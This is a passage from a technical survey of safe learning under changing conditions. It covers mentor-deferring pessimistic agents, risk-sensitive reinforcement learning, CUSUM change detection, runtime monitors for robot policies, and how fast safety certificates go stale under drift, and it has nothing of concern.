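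The theorems also assume that the agent can recover. Cheung and colleagues require that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. A robot that has broken beyond repair cannot do this, so their bound does not apply to it. Ding and Lavaei start every episode from the same state, so a car that crashes in one episode starts the next undamaged. Adaptive conformal inference gives a guarantee for a sequence that continues after each error. Wu and colleagues assume a known upper limit on how much harm a violation can do, which is hard to set for a death.

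An agent could give rare bad outcomes more weight than an average does. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximize

(1/β)·ln E[exp(β × total reward)]

where E is the expected value and a negative β makes the agent cautious. Suppose a policy earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its average is 9, but with β = −1 its score is only 2.3, so the agent would prefer a policy that always earns 3. Ding and colleagues again use restarts, and they also give a version that detects change itself and does almost as well without knowing the variation budget.

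This caution makes the guarantee much weaker. The regret bound includes a factor of e^(|β|H), which is about 22,000 for β = −1 and ten steps per episode. Ding and colleagues prove that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable. The method also has no separate safety limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh a small risk of disaster.

A cap suits problems in which each violation does fairly little harm and the agent can make up for it. An advertiser that overspends one day can spend less the next, and a recommender system can still be useful despite some poor suggestions. A cap on its own does not suit a robot that one fall would destroy, or a drug that could be fatal in overdose. Many real systems involve both kinds of harm. An insulin controller could have a cap on days with slightly high blood sugar, but it would need a separate rule against any dose that might cause a dangerous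 low. To apply that rule, it would again need certificates for individual doses, and those could go stale as the patient's sensitivity to insulin changed.

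## The view that the agent should assume the worst and ask for help

An insulin controller cannot safely test doses to find out which are fatal. The fourth view is that an agent that must not make even one fatal error should plan for the worst and ask a mentor for help, and never learn about danger by trial and error.

On this view, an agent should ask for help because its own experience cannot show whether an action it has never taken leads to lasting success or to disaster. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Someone else must provide the missing knowledge before the agent acts. Designers can provide some of it in advance, as a drift bound or a backup controller, but then they must foresee what could go wrong. A mentor can deal with a situation when it arises, as in the paper's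 example of a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in difficult cases.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent like this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent gives each model a prior weight, with the weights summing to 1, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a model gains weight when it predicts events better than the others.

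At every step, the agent goes down the list in order of weight until the total exceeds a threshold β. The models it has counted form its set of plausible worlds. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of (min over plausible worlds ν of V(π, ν))

Here V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of policy π in world ν, scaled between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less.

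For example, suppose three models have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A bold policy is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the three models, and a careful one is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. With β = 0.85, the set contains the first two models and the agent chooses the bold policy, which has a worst case of 0.8. With β = 0.95, the set contains all three and the agent chooses the careful policy.

This agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can let a mentor choose an action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the real mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If its worst-case value is 0.3, the mentor's value is 0.8 and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between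 0 and 2, the agent defers with 25% probability. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. Both results hold only in the limit, and only if the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy. Running the agent takes far too much computation unless the lists are very simple.

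### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem concerns events that have not yet happened. For any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the designers can choose β so that the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to tell the agent what E is, or even know how to describe it.

The proof compares the true world with a second world that behaves exactly like it until E happens, after which every reward is 0 forever. Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so no data can lower the second world's weight relative to the true world's. If the second world is in the set of plausible worlds, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of 0, defers to the mentor.

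The twin drops out of the set only if its weight falls too far, which can happen if chance events make the true world look unlikely. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is therefore at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the twin's prior weight. If w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, the risk is at most 1%. With β = 0.95, the formula gives 50, which is no guarantee at all.

Because the prior weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 worlds can have a weight of 0.001 or more. An agent with β = 0.99999 can therefore have a guarantee of 1% or better for at most 1,000 doomed twins. The designers can raise β to cover more events, but this enlarges the set of plausible worlds and makes the agent more cautious about everything.

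### Worlds that change by a rule

A world-model can depend on the whole history, including the number of steps so far. In one model, an action may become fatal at step 10,000, and in another it may be dangerous every winter. The agent can therefore prepare for a change that has never occurred, which is not possible with a trigger like that of Holzapfel and colleagues.

This protection has a limit, because the agent cannot give much weight to every possible step at which the danger might begin. Suppose an action may become fatal at some unknown step. The agent gives a prior weight of 1/2 to the world in which this never happens and 1/(2n(n + 1)) to the world in which it happens at step n, so the weights add up to 1. At first the mentor makes every decision and takes the action at each step without harm.

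Each harmless step rules out one more date. After t steps, the world in which the action never becomes fatal has a weight of (t + 1)/(t + 2). With β = 0.95, this weight alone exceeds the threshold after 19 steps, and the set of plausible worlds then contains no world in which the action becomes fatal. If the action is due to become fatal at step 1,000, the agent will take it with a stale certificate. With β = 0.99999, the agent stays cautious for about 100,000 steps. The theorem still holds, since the designers can choose a β that keeps the agent cautious until any given date, but in this example no β below 1 does so for every date.

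A second limit is that the theorem covers only unprecedented events. Suppose E is giving a patient 20 units of insulin, and the mentor does this once without disaster. The doomed twin predicted rewards of 0 from then on. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above 0, so the next reward rules the twin out, and the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid that dose. This matters because a stale certificate usually concerns an action that someone has taken before. A narrower event, such as giving 20 units after the patient has lost 10 kilograms, may still be unprecedented, but the agent can treat it separately only if its observations show the weight loss.

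Finally, the guarantee requires the true world to be on the list. The longest list that Cohen and Hutter consider includes every world that a computer program could generate step by step using random numbers. A list short enough to use in practice may leave out the change that occurs.

### Deciding in advance what not to learn

If the agent never narrowed its set of plausible worlds, the set could not go stale, provided it contained the true world. But the agent would learn nothing from its data and would have to keep asking the same questions. If it narrows the set, it assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

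Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, propose a compromise for economic decisions. The decision-maker tries to learn the features of the world that stay fixed, but not those that vary in ways she does not understand. They illustrate this with an urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss at the start permanently sets the colour of one ball, called the coin ball. Of the other four, at least one is black and at least one is white.

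If the urn never changes and she returns each ball after drawing it, she can learn the share of black balls from repeated draws. In another version, a different person who knows nothing about earlier draws refills the urn with four new balls before every draw. She can then learn only the colour of the coin ball. If it is black, the next urn contains two to four black balls, so the chance of drawing black is between 40% and 80%, however many draws she has seen.

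Her beliefs about the coin ball can narrow. She considers many theories of the past draws, each with its own assumptions about the four other balls at every draw. She discards a theory if it makes the observed draws less than α times as probable as the best theory does. She repeats this test after each draw, so a discarded theory can return. With α = 0.1 and three black balls in the first five draws, she puts the probability that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer record allows more explanations. New data can therefore make her less certain, whereas SafeOpt's intervals can only shrink.

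An agent could treat a safety measure in the same way. For example, it would learn how a car responds to its brakes and always assume the worst permitted weather. A change in the weather within the permitted range could not then make its certificates stale.

The difficulty is dividing the features correctly. Epstein and Schneider assume a division without explaining how to choose it. If someone secretly swaps the black coin ball for a white one, the chance of drawing black may be as low as 20%, while the decision-maker still thinks it is at least 40%.

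Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds on how well an agent can do when it must learn from experience which set of probabilities applies. In their framework, each model assigns every action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. At each step, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the objects it handles, but people's behaviour fits only a range of probabilities and may depend on their earlier encounters with the robot.

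The value of an action is its lowest expected reward over the set. If one action earns at least 0.4 per step whatever the environment does, and another earns at least 0.3, the agent's benchmark is 0.4 per step. The agent's regret is the benchmark for the whole run minus its expected total reward when the environment behaves as harmfully as the model allows.

Appel and Kosoy give bounds on regret that grow roughly as √T over T rounds for a set of linear problems, where they improve on an earlier bound by Kosoy, and for episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. The agent's average shortfall therefore shrinks towards 0 even if the environment changes at every step. Ding and Lavaei's bounds do not guarantee this under steady change, mainly because their benchmark is stricter. Appel and Kosoy require only that the agent match what it could have guaranteed in the worst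 case.

This guarantee is useful for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. But the agent has no mentor and has to learn the sets by trying actions. The sets also stay the same after every history, so no action can permanently lower the reward that the agent could still guarantee. The framework therefore does not cover fatal errors, which do lower it permanently.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

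*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns about danger only from a mentor. At each step, the agent sees n numbers that describe the current situation, then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent never sees the probabilities, since in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened.

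The aim is for the agent's chance of survival to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, while the share of steps at which it asks for help goes to 0. Small risks at each step add up, so a mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

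To reuse an answer, the agent needs a guarantee that it still applies in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume such a guarantee, which they call local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance d from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most G·d, for some constant G. With G = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point of risk.

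This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, there are problems in which the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

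For instance, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, there are 10,000 sections and G = 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. Its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result rules out such patchwork policies by requiring the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires that the class have a finite VC dimension and that situations not concentrate too heavily in a small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. The other version allows an adversary to choose the situations,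 but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answer. Before following a candidate, it also asks the mentor unless the mentor has already recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the harm from each one. Together, they reduce the agent's extra risk over the whole run towards 0.

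### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2024 result is about avoiding catastrophe and doesn't measure whether the agent gets anything done. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend it to Markov decision processes in which the agent cannot return from some states and nobody resets it. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent ends up in a ditch that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it then misses counts against it. Many earlier measures would compare the two only from the ditch onwards.

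The agent uses almost the same rule for asking for help. The new result is a proof that avoiding catastrophe in this strong sense also leads to good rewards. Because the agent never observes the risks, its behaviour does not depend on them, so the earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use a definition that measures how far the agent strays from the states the mentor would have reached. If the agent's total extra risk is at most R for every such definition, it loses at most (T + 1)·R in reward over T steps.

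Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow at most as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

times logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Leaving those out, an agent that describes situations by a single number needs about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers, it needs about 534,000, so it asks more than half the time. To ask at only 1% of steps, it would need a run of 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T in such cases and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

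### When the mentor's answers go out of date

These results depend on the mentor's policy staying fixed. In the 2024 model, the risks may vary from step to step, but Plaut and colleagues note that the fixed policy and local generalization together limit how much.

Suppose a mentor has shown a car how fast to take a bend, and the road later freezes. If the description of the situation includes the road temperature, the icy bend is far from anything the car has asked about, so it asks again. Without the temperature, the bend looks familiar and the car drives at the old speed. A real driver would slow down, but the theory assumes the mentor always gives the same answer to the same description.

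The designers could include the time in the description, so that old answers gradually become unfamiliar. If each step adds 0.001 to the distance and the agent asks at distances above 0.1, an answer lasts 100 steps. The agent then has to ask about every recurring situation at least once every 100 steps or so, and its questions never become rare. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound on the number of questions increases with the range of situations, and that range now grows with time.

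Cohen and Hutter let the mentor's policy depend on the whole history, so the mentor may change according to a rule. But their mentor bases its decisions on the same history that the agent has. A supervisor who looks out of the window and sees ice that the car's sensors miss has knowledge that neither theory represents. Such a supervisor could be very useful in practice, but only if the car asks for help. The car asks least in situations it classifies as familiar, which are exactly the situations where stale certificates arise.

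Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar data, and building one remains a major open problem. An imperfect detector could miss a change even when the description contains the relevant information.

The mentor may be out of date too. All these results compare the agent with the mentor, so they don't protect against a mistake that both make. If a patient has become more sensitive to a drug and the doctor doesn't know it, an agent that gives the doctor's usual dose has no regret, however badly the patient reacts. As the agent asks fewer questions, the doctor may also have fewer chances to notice that conditions have changed.

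Even a well-informed mentor can be too slow. Both research groups model help as arriving within the same step, before anything happens. But a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while a human driver takes two seconds to respond. Until the driver responds, the car needs a backup controller that is safe in the unfamiliar conditions that triggered the request for help.

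## Whether a dangerous change can be noticed before it does harm

An agent can ask for help or switch to a backup controller in time only if it notices a change before the change does harm. The agent can't notice some changes that early, whatever method it uses.

### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose an action with a safety certificate stays safe forever in one world but becomes fatal at step t in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. Until the agent takes the action at step t or later, each reading has the same probability in both worlds, and therefore so does each choice the agent makes.

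Let q be the probability that the agent takes the action at step t or later in the first world. In the second world, the agent takes the action after the change with the same probability. The first such attempt is fatal, so the agent's risk of death in that world is q.

The designer doesn't know t, so the risk must be at most δ for every t, including the next step. The chance that the agent ever takes the action again must then be at most δ, even in the world where the action is safe. With δ = 1%, the agent has to give up the action in at least 99% of runs. Taking the action rarely doesn't help, because an agent that takes it with a probability of 0.1% at each step reaches the 1% limit in about ten steps. A long safe record doesn't help either, because every harmless use before step t is equally likely in both worlds.

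The argument also applies to the backup controller and to doing nothing. Suppose the agent has ten options, any one of which could become fatal without warning, and its chance of ever taking each option again must be at most 1%. Those chances add up to at most 10%, but the agent must take one of the ten at the next step, so no agent can meet the requirement. This gives a precise meaning to the remark by Holzapfel and colleagues that advance safety guarantees under arbitrary change are ill-posed.

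Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study a less deadly version of this problem. They call a change dormant if the readings under the current policy have exactly the same probabilities with and without it. For example, a robot that doesn't use one of its joints can't learn whether that joint has weakened, however long it works, but its next task may depend on it. The robot has to test the joint on purpose. In their method, it makes test movements and compares the response with those expected from a healthy joint and a weakened one.

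After the tests, the robot calculates a lower bound on its performance in each task it might receive, and uses a fallback policy for any task whose bound is too low. The bound is the predicted average minus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations, where α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 5%, an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the bound is about 56. Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one mechanism changes and that the changed mechanism keeps at least a known amount of its strength. The tests must also do no lasting damage, so the robot cannot test an action that may have become fatal.

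### Assumptions that defeat the argument

The argument fails if there is a bound on how fast the environment can drift, because the bound rules out a sudden change. The agent can then rely on a certificate until drift could have used up its margin.

A limit on how fast a system can move similarly gives its controller time to learn before the system becomes unsafe. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) considers a controller with so little information about its system that it may be unable to certify any action as safe. The controller does have the system's maximum speed and a function h that is positive inside the safe region. Suppose h is 0.6 and changes by at most 1 per metre, and the system moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Then h cannot reach 0 for at least three seconds. The controller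 uses that time to try informative inputs, and Capone and colleagues prove that it will find a certified action before the system reaches the boundary if it takes readings often enough. The method needs no backup controller, but the theorem does not cover systems whose response to inputs changes along the way.

The argument fails if there is a warning signal, because the two worlds then produce different readings before the harm. A worn bearing may vibrate for days before it seizes, and an agent with a vibration sensor can stop using the motor in time. If one bearing in ten seizes without vibrating first, the sensor does not protect the agent from those failures.

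The agent can also learn about a dangerous action from a safer one that changes with it. Suppose the safety measure differs by at most 2 per unit of distance between settings, and the agent tests a gentle setting 0.1 away from its normal one. If the gentle setting's measure has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, the normal setting's measure could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, so the normal setting loses its certificate without being tried. The inference fails if the change breaks the assumed similarity. For example, a fault that appears only above a certain motor speed could leave the gentle flights looking normal.

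If the agent can survive the first failure, that failure provides the data needed to notice the change. The safety proof of Holzapfel and colleagues relies on this. One filmed comparison shows why it can work. The quadcopter under ordinary SafeOpt failed two steps after the change, which left time to react.

Finally, the agent may have outside information. Tomashevskiy's survey gives the example of a self-driving car whose speed limit of 40 miles per hour, chosen under test conditions, could become unsafe in rain or snow. A weather report lets the car slow down before it skids. Failure statistics can also help. If an action's estimated chance of becoming fatal is one in a million per step, based on records from similar machines, using it for 1,000 steps carries a risk of about 0.1%. This figure is an average over the possible times of the change, so it does not meet the stricter requirement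 of low risk for every possible time t of the change, but many designers would accept it.

### How long an alarm takes

Even when the agent gets readings from the changed action, noise hides the change at first. Statisticians originally studied this delay for quality control in factories. Their best-known method for detecting a change is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

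The CUSUM needs a probability distribution f₀ for readings before the change and another, f₁, for readings after it. Each reading y receives a score

ℓ(y) = ln(f₁(y)/f₀(y))

which is positive if the reading fits f₁ better. The method adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below 0:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(yₙ)), with W₀ = 0

It raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, the average score is negative, so W keeps returning to 0. Afterwards the average is positive and W climbs. The floor at 0 prevents a long safe record from delaying the alarm.

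Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the change lowers the average reading by d standard deviations. A reading z standard deviations below the old average then has a score of d·z − d²/2. For example, if d = 1 and four successive readings have z = 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.4, their scores are −0.3, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9. W starts at 0, stays there after the first reading, and then rises to 1.0, 1.4 and 2.3. After the change, the average score is d²/2, which is the information per observation.

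Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, Lorden judged a detector by the average time between false alarms, γ, and by its average delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both the time of the change and the readings that came before it. With a threshold of ln γ, the CUSUM's average time between false alarms is at least γ, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), and its delay is approximately

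ln γ / (information per observation)

No other method with the same rate of false alarms can do much better when γ is large.

For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, ln γ is 6.9. Detection takes about 6.9/0.5 = 14 steps for a drop of one standard deviation, about 6.9/4.5 = 1.5 steps for a drop of three, and about 1,400 steps for a drop of a tenth. These figures are approximate because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. For a drop of one standard deviation, a threshold of about 5.1 is already enough for one false alarm per 1,000 steps, and it shortens the delay to between ten and eleven steps.

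*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulated run in which the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift after 60 readings. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but causes a false alarm at step 112. Xie and colleagues add that 60 readings take two months at one per day and one second at 60 per second. An agent can therefore detect a change sooner by taking readings more often, provided that the noise in each reading is independent.

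The agent must also choose what size of drop to look for. A CUSUM designed for a drop of three standard deviations gives each reading a score of 3z − 4.5. If the real drop is only one standard deviation, the average score is −1.5, so W keeps falling back to 0 and an alarm comes only by chance. Methods that search over many sizes avoid this problem but usually need more computation.

Monitoring many settings also lengthens the delay. An agent that monitors 100 settings separately must limit each one to about one false alarm per 100,000 steps to keep the total at one per 1,000. The delay in detecting a drop of one standard deviation then rises from 14 readings to 23.

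Only readings that the change affects count towards these totals. If the agent uses a setting once every 50 steps, 14 readings take 700 steps. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) attributes late detection to too few readings or to a detector that fails despite having enough. To avoid a shortage of readings, the learning algorithm in *DARLING* (2026) forces probes at a chosen frequency, such as 0.05, or one every 20 rounds. However, if the probed action has become fatal, the probe causes the accident it was meant to prevent.

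When the first bad step may be fatal, the right measure is the chance of an alarm at the first opportunity, not the average delay. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart, an older method that judges each reading by itself, maximizes this chance for a given rate of false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, it signals when a reading is at least 3.09 standard deviations below the normal mean. It detects a drop of three standard deviations at the first reading 46% of the time, but a drop of one only 2% of the time. If the reading comes from the dangerous action itself, even an immediate alarm comes after the first exposure.

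### How much margin covers the delay

Suppose a setting's safety measure is 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.1, as in earlier examples, so the standard deviation of the noise is 0.32. The agent uses the setting at every step and allows one false alarm per 1,000 steps. An abrupt drop then has these effects:

| Drop in standard deviations | Drop in safety measure | Steps until alarm | Safety measure after drop |
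|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 55 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 14 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 3.5 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.5 | −0.45 |

The first two drops do no harm however late the alarm comes, because the margin is larger than either drop. The other two trigger an alarm within a few steps, but every step before the alarm is unsafe. A faster detector reduces the number of unsafe steps but cannot bring it to zero, so the margin must cover the whole of an abrupt drop to prevent all harm from it.

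Small drops are dangerous if they add up before the agent notices them. Three drops of 0.2 in quick succession would take the setting from 0.5 to −0.1. A small drop is also dangerous if the margin was already small. With a margin of 0.2, a drop of 0.32 makes the setting unsafe by 0.12, and the agent would use it about 14 more times before the alarm.

If the safety measure declines steadily, the margin needs to cover only the decline before the alarm. Suppose the measure falls by L per step and the noise variance is σ². The information in the first T readings is roughly L²T³/(6σ²), and an alarm becomes likely when this reaches 6.9. With L = 0.001, that takes about 160 steps and the measure falls by 0.16. With L = 0.01, it takes about 35 steps and the measure falls by 0.35. With L = 0.05, it takes about 12 steps and the measure falls by 0.59. Faster drift therefore triggers an earlier alarm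 but needs a larger margin. These figures are averages for a detector that knows the shape of the decline, so a careful designer would add more margin.

A margin can also cover an abrupt change if the harm takes time to follow. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes ten readings per second, and its wheels suddenly lose some grip. The robot travels about 2.8 metres before the alarm if the loss shifts the readings by one standard deviation, but only about 0.4 metres if it shifts them by three, because the alarm then needs just two readings. An obstacle must be at least this distance plus the robot's stopping distance on the slippery floor away.

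### What each view needs in order to act in time

An agent whose certificates weaken at a known rate needs no alarm, but it does need a correct drift bound.

An agent that watches for change needs readings that reveal the change and enough time to respond. It must either get a warning from something other than the dangerous action or survive the first few steps after the change. It then needs a fallback that is safe in the new conditions. If it has to learn a new policy instead, the learning time adds to the detection delay, and Tomashevskiy warns that slow recovery can lead to bursts of unsafe behaviour.

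When total violations are capped, the designer can estimate how much of the cap a late alarm will use. In the example with a margin of 0.2 and a drop of 0.32, each change leads to 14 violations of 0.12, or about 1.7 in total, and ten such changes add up to about 17. A higher cap can absorb the delay, but the agent has to survive every violation.

An agent that relies on a mentor needs a reason to ask before it acts. The situation may look unfamiliar, or one of the agent's plausible models may predict disaster. A dormant change does not make the situation look unfamiliar, but an agent like Cohen and Hutter's can avoid the action if it still considers the fatal world plausible. It must then stop choosing the action on its own, as the two-world argument requires. A mentor who knows about the change and answers in time can permit the action in the safe world and forbid it in the fatal one.

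### Monitoring learned controllers

Researchers have recently built monitors for neural networks that control robots, where nobody can write down the distribution of readings in advance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a robot's movements still agree with its barrier certificate. In this version, the certificate's risk score B should not rise on average.

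The monitor starts each episode with M = 1 and updates it after every step:

M ← M·(1 + λ·(change in B))

λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor may choose a new λ at each step based on earlier readings in the episode, but the factor in brackets must never be negative. If the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average, and the probability that it reaches 1/α during the episode is at most α. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% per episode, however often the monitor checks.

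This guarantee does not limit how late the alarm can come. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 at every step, reaching 1, the lowest score an unsafe state can have, after 18 steps. With λ = 10, each step multiplies M by 1.5, and the alarm comes at step 8, when B is 0.5. With λ = 2, the factor is 1.1 and the alarm would need 32 steps. By then the robot may already have left the safe region. Cao and colleagues let the designer favour earlier alarms by accepting a higher bound on false alarms. They also state that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not directly predict harm.

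They tested it on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When an alarm triggered a preset intervention, fewer runs became unsafe, and the monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step. Cao and colleagues also describe an earlier detector that applies the CUSUM to such policies with a threshold calibrated on successful runs, which could go stale if normal behaviour changes.

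A monitor's average detection time can be misleading without a miss rate, because the average may leave out failures the monitor never detected. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which presents a monitor that reads a policy's internal activity, averages detection time over only the failed runs in which the monitor fires. By this definition, a monitor that fires at step 10 in five of ten failed runs and never fires in the other five has an average of 10. A second monitor that fires at step 10 in the same five runs and at step 50 in the rest has an average of 30, although it is more useful if step 50 is still early enough to prevent harm.

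Long warning times can also come from a monitor that warns too often, because it will usually have warned long before any failure, whether or not it can predict failures. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested warning scores on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action policy, with part of the camera's view blocked. One type of score had an AUROC between about 0.57 and 0.67. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without failure, so 0.5 is chance. The reported lead times were 375 to 430, presumably in time steps, but the monitor issued about 6.5 to 7 warnings per episode in the settings with a reported count.

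Combining monitors may work better than using one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system in which one detector flags inconsistent movements and another flags a lack of progress on the task. In simulations and on real robots, the combination allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector. It also needed no examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

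*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) gives the clearest measurements of delay, for a robot working beside a partner whose behaviour suddenly switches. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came within three control steps (150 milliseconds) of the switch. The best method without special assistance detected 85.7% of switches on average. By the CUSUM formula, a switch must shift the readings by about 2.1 standard deviations to be detected in three steps on average, with one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

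After a switch, the robot had 2.34 collisions per episode without detection and about 0.99 to 1.29 with it, depending on the method. The paper concludes that the main obstacle to safety was detecting the switch reliably, not responding to it. Even the best methods left about one collision per episode, which may be tolerable for a light robot arm but not for a machine that could kill someone on first contact.

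## Whether an agent can re-test its actions as fast as the world drifts

An agent that may not notice a change in time has to renew its certificates before they expire. All of its certificates age at every step, but it can usually test only one action per step.

### How many certificates an agent can keep

A simple count illustrates the problem. Suppose every action has a lower bound of 0.5 just after a test, the drift bound is 0.05, and a test of one action reveals nothing about the others. Under the rule in TVSafeOpt, each certificate lasts nine steps. An agent that tests its actions in turn can therefore keep nine of them certified, because a tenth would make every test one step late. If the drift bound doubles to 0.1, each certificate lasts four steps and the agent can keep only four actions. With a margin of m after each test, the number is about

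m/L − 1

The agent also has to test its actions on a schedule. If it picked one of the nine actions at random at each step, any given action would have a 35% chance of going untested for nine steps, and its certificate would then lapse.

If each test renews the certificates of k similar actions, the agent can keep about k times as many actions certified. The gain is a little smaller in practice because actions that weren't tested directly start with less margin. For example, if the safety measure can differ by 2 per unit of distance, a setting 0.05 away from the tested one starts with a bound of 0.4, and its certificate lasts seven steps instead of nine.

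Noise reduces the number of actions an agent can keep. If a renewal takes three tests, the agent can keep only a third as many. It also cannot average over a very long record, because the older readings are out of date. Suppose every action has a true margin of 0.5, the drift bound is 0.001, the noise variance is 0.1, and the agent averages the last four readings of each action. Two standard deviations of noise in that average take up 0.32 of the margin, leaving 0.18 for drift. With N actions in rotation, the four readings are on average 2.5N steps old just before the next test, so the true margin may have drifted by up to 0.0025N from their average. The agent can therefore keep 73 actions, compared with 499 without noise. Averaging three or five readings instead of four gives 67 or 72 actions, and doubling the drift bound reduces the 73 to 36.

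Faster drift thus makes the safe set smaller. In a fixed world, an agent that tests slowly or has noisy sensors still reaches the same safe set eventually, but drift limits the set's size no matter how long the agent runs. The agent must also divide its tests between exploring new settings and renewing old certificates. If the agent in the first example uses every third step to explore, it can keep six certificates instead of nine.

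The TVSafeOpt algorithm of Li and colleagues chooses its tests as SafeOpt does, without scheduling renewals. It does not test a certified setting that can neither be the best nor enlarge the safe set, so the setting eventually drops out of the safe set unless tests of nearby settings renew its certificate. This saves tests, but the setting may be missing when conditions change and it becomes the best one.

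### Why a settled agent stops learning

Engineers met a related problem decades ago in adaptive control, where a controller keeps estimating the properties of the system it controls. Suppose y is the system's deviation from its target, u is the control input, and

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ

with a and b unknown. If the controller settles on u = −k·y, each deviation is (a − bk) times the one before, so the data reveal only the combination a − bk. With k = 1.2, the values a = 1.2 and b = 1 fit the data exactly as well as a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Once y reaches 0, the data reveal nothing at all.

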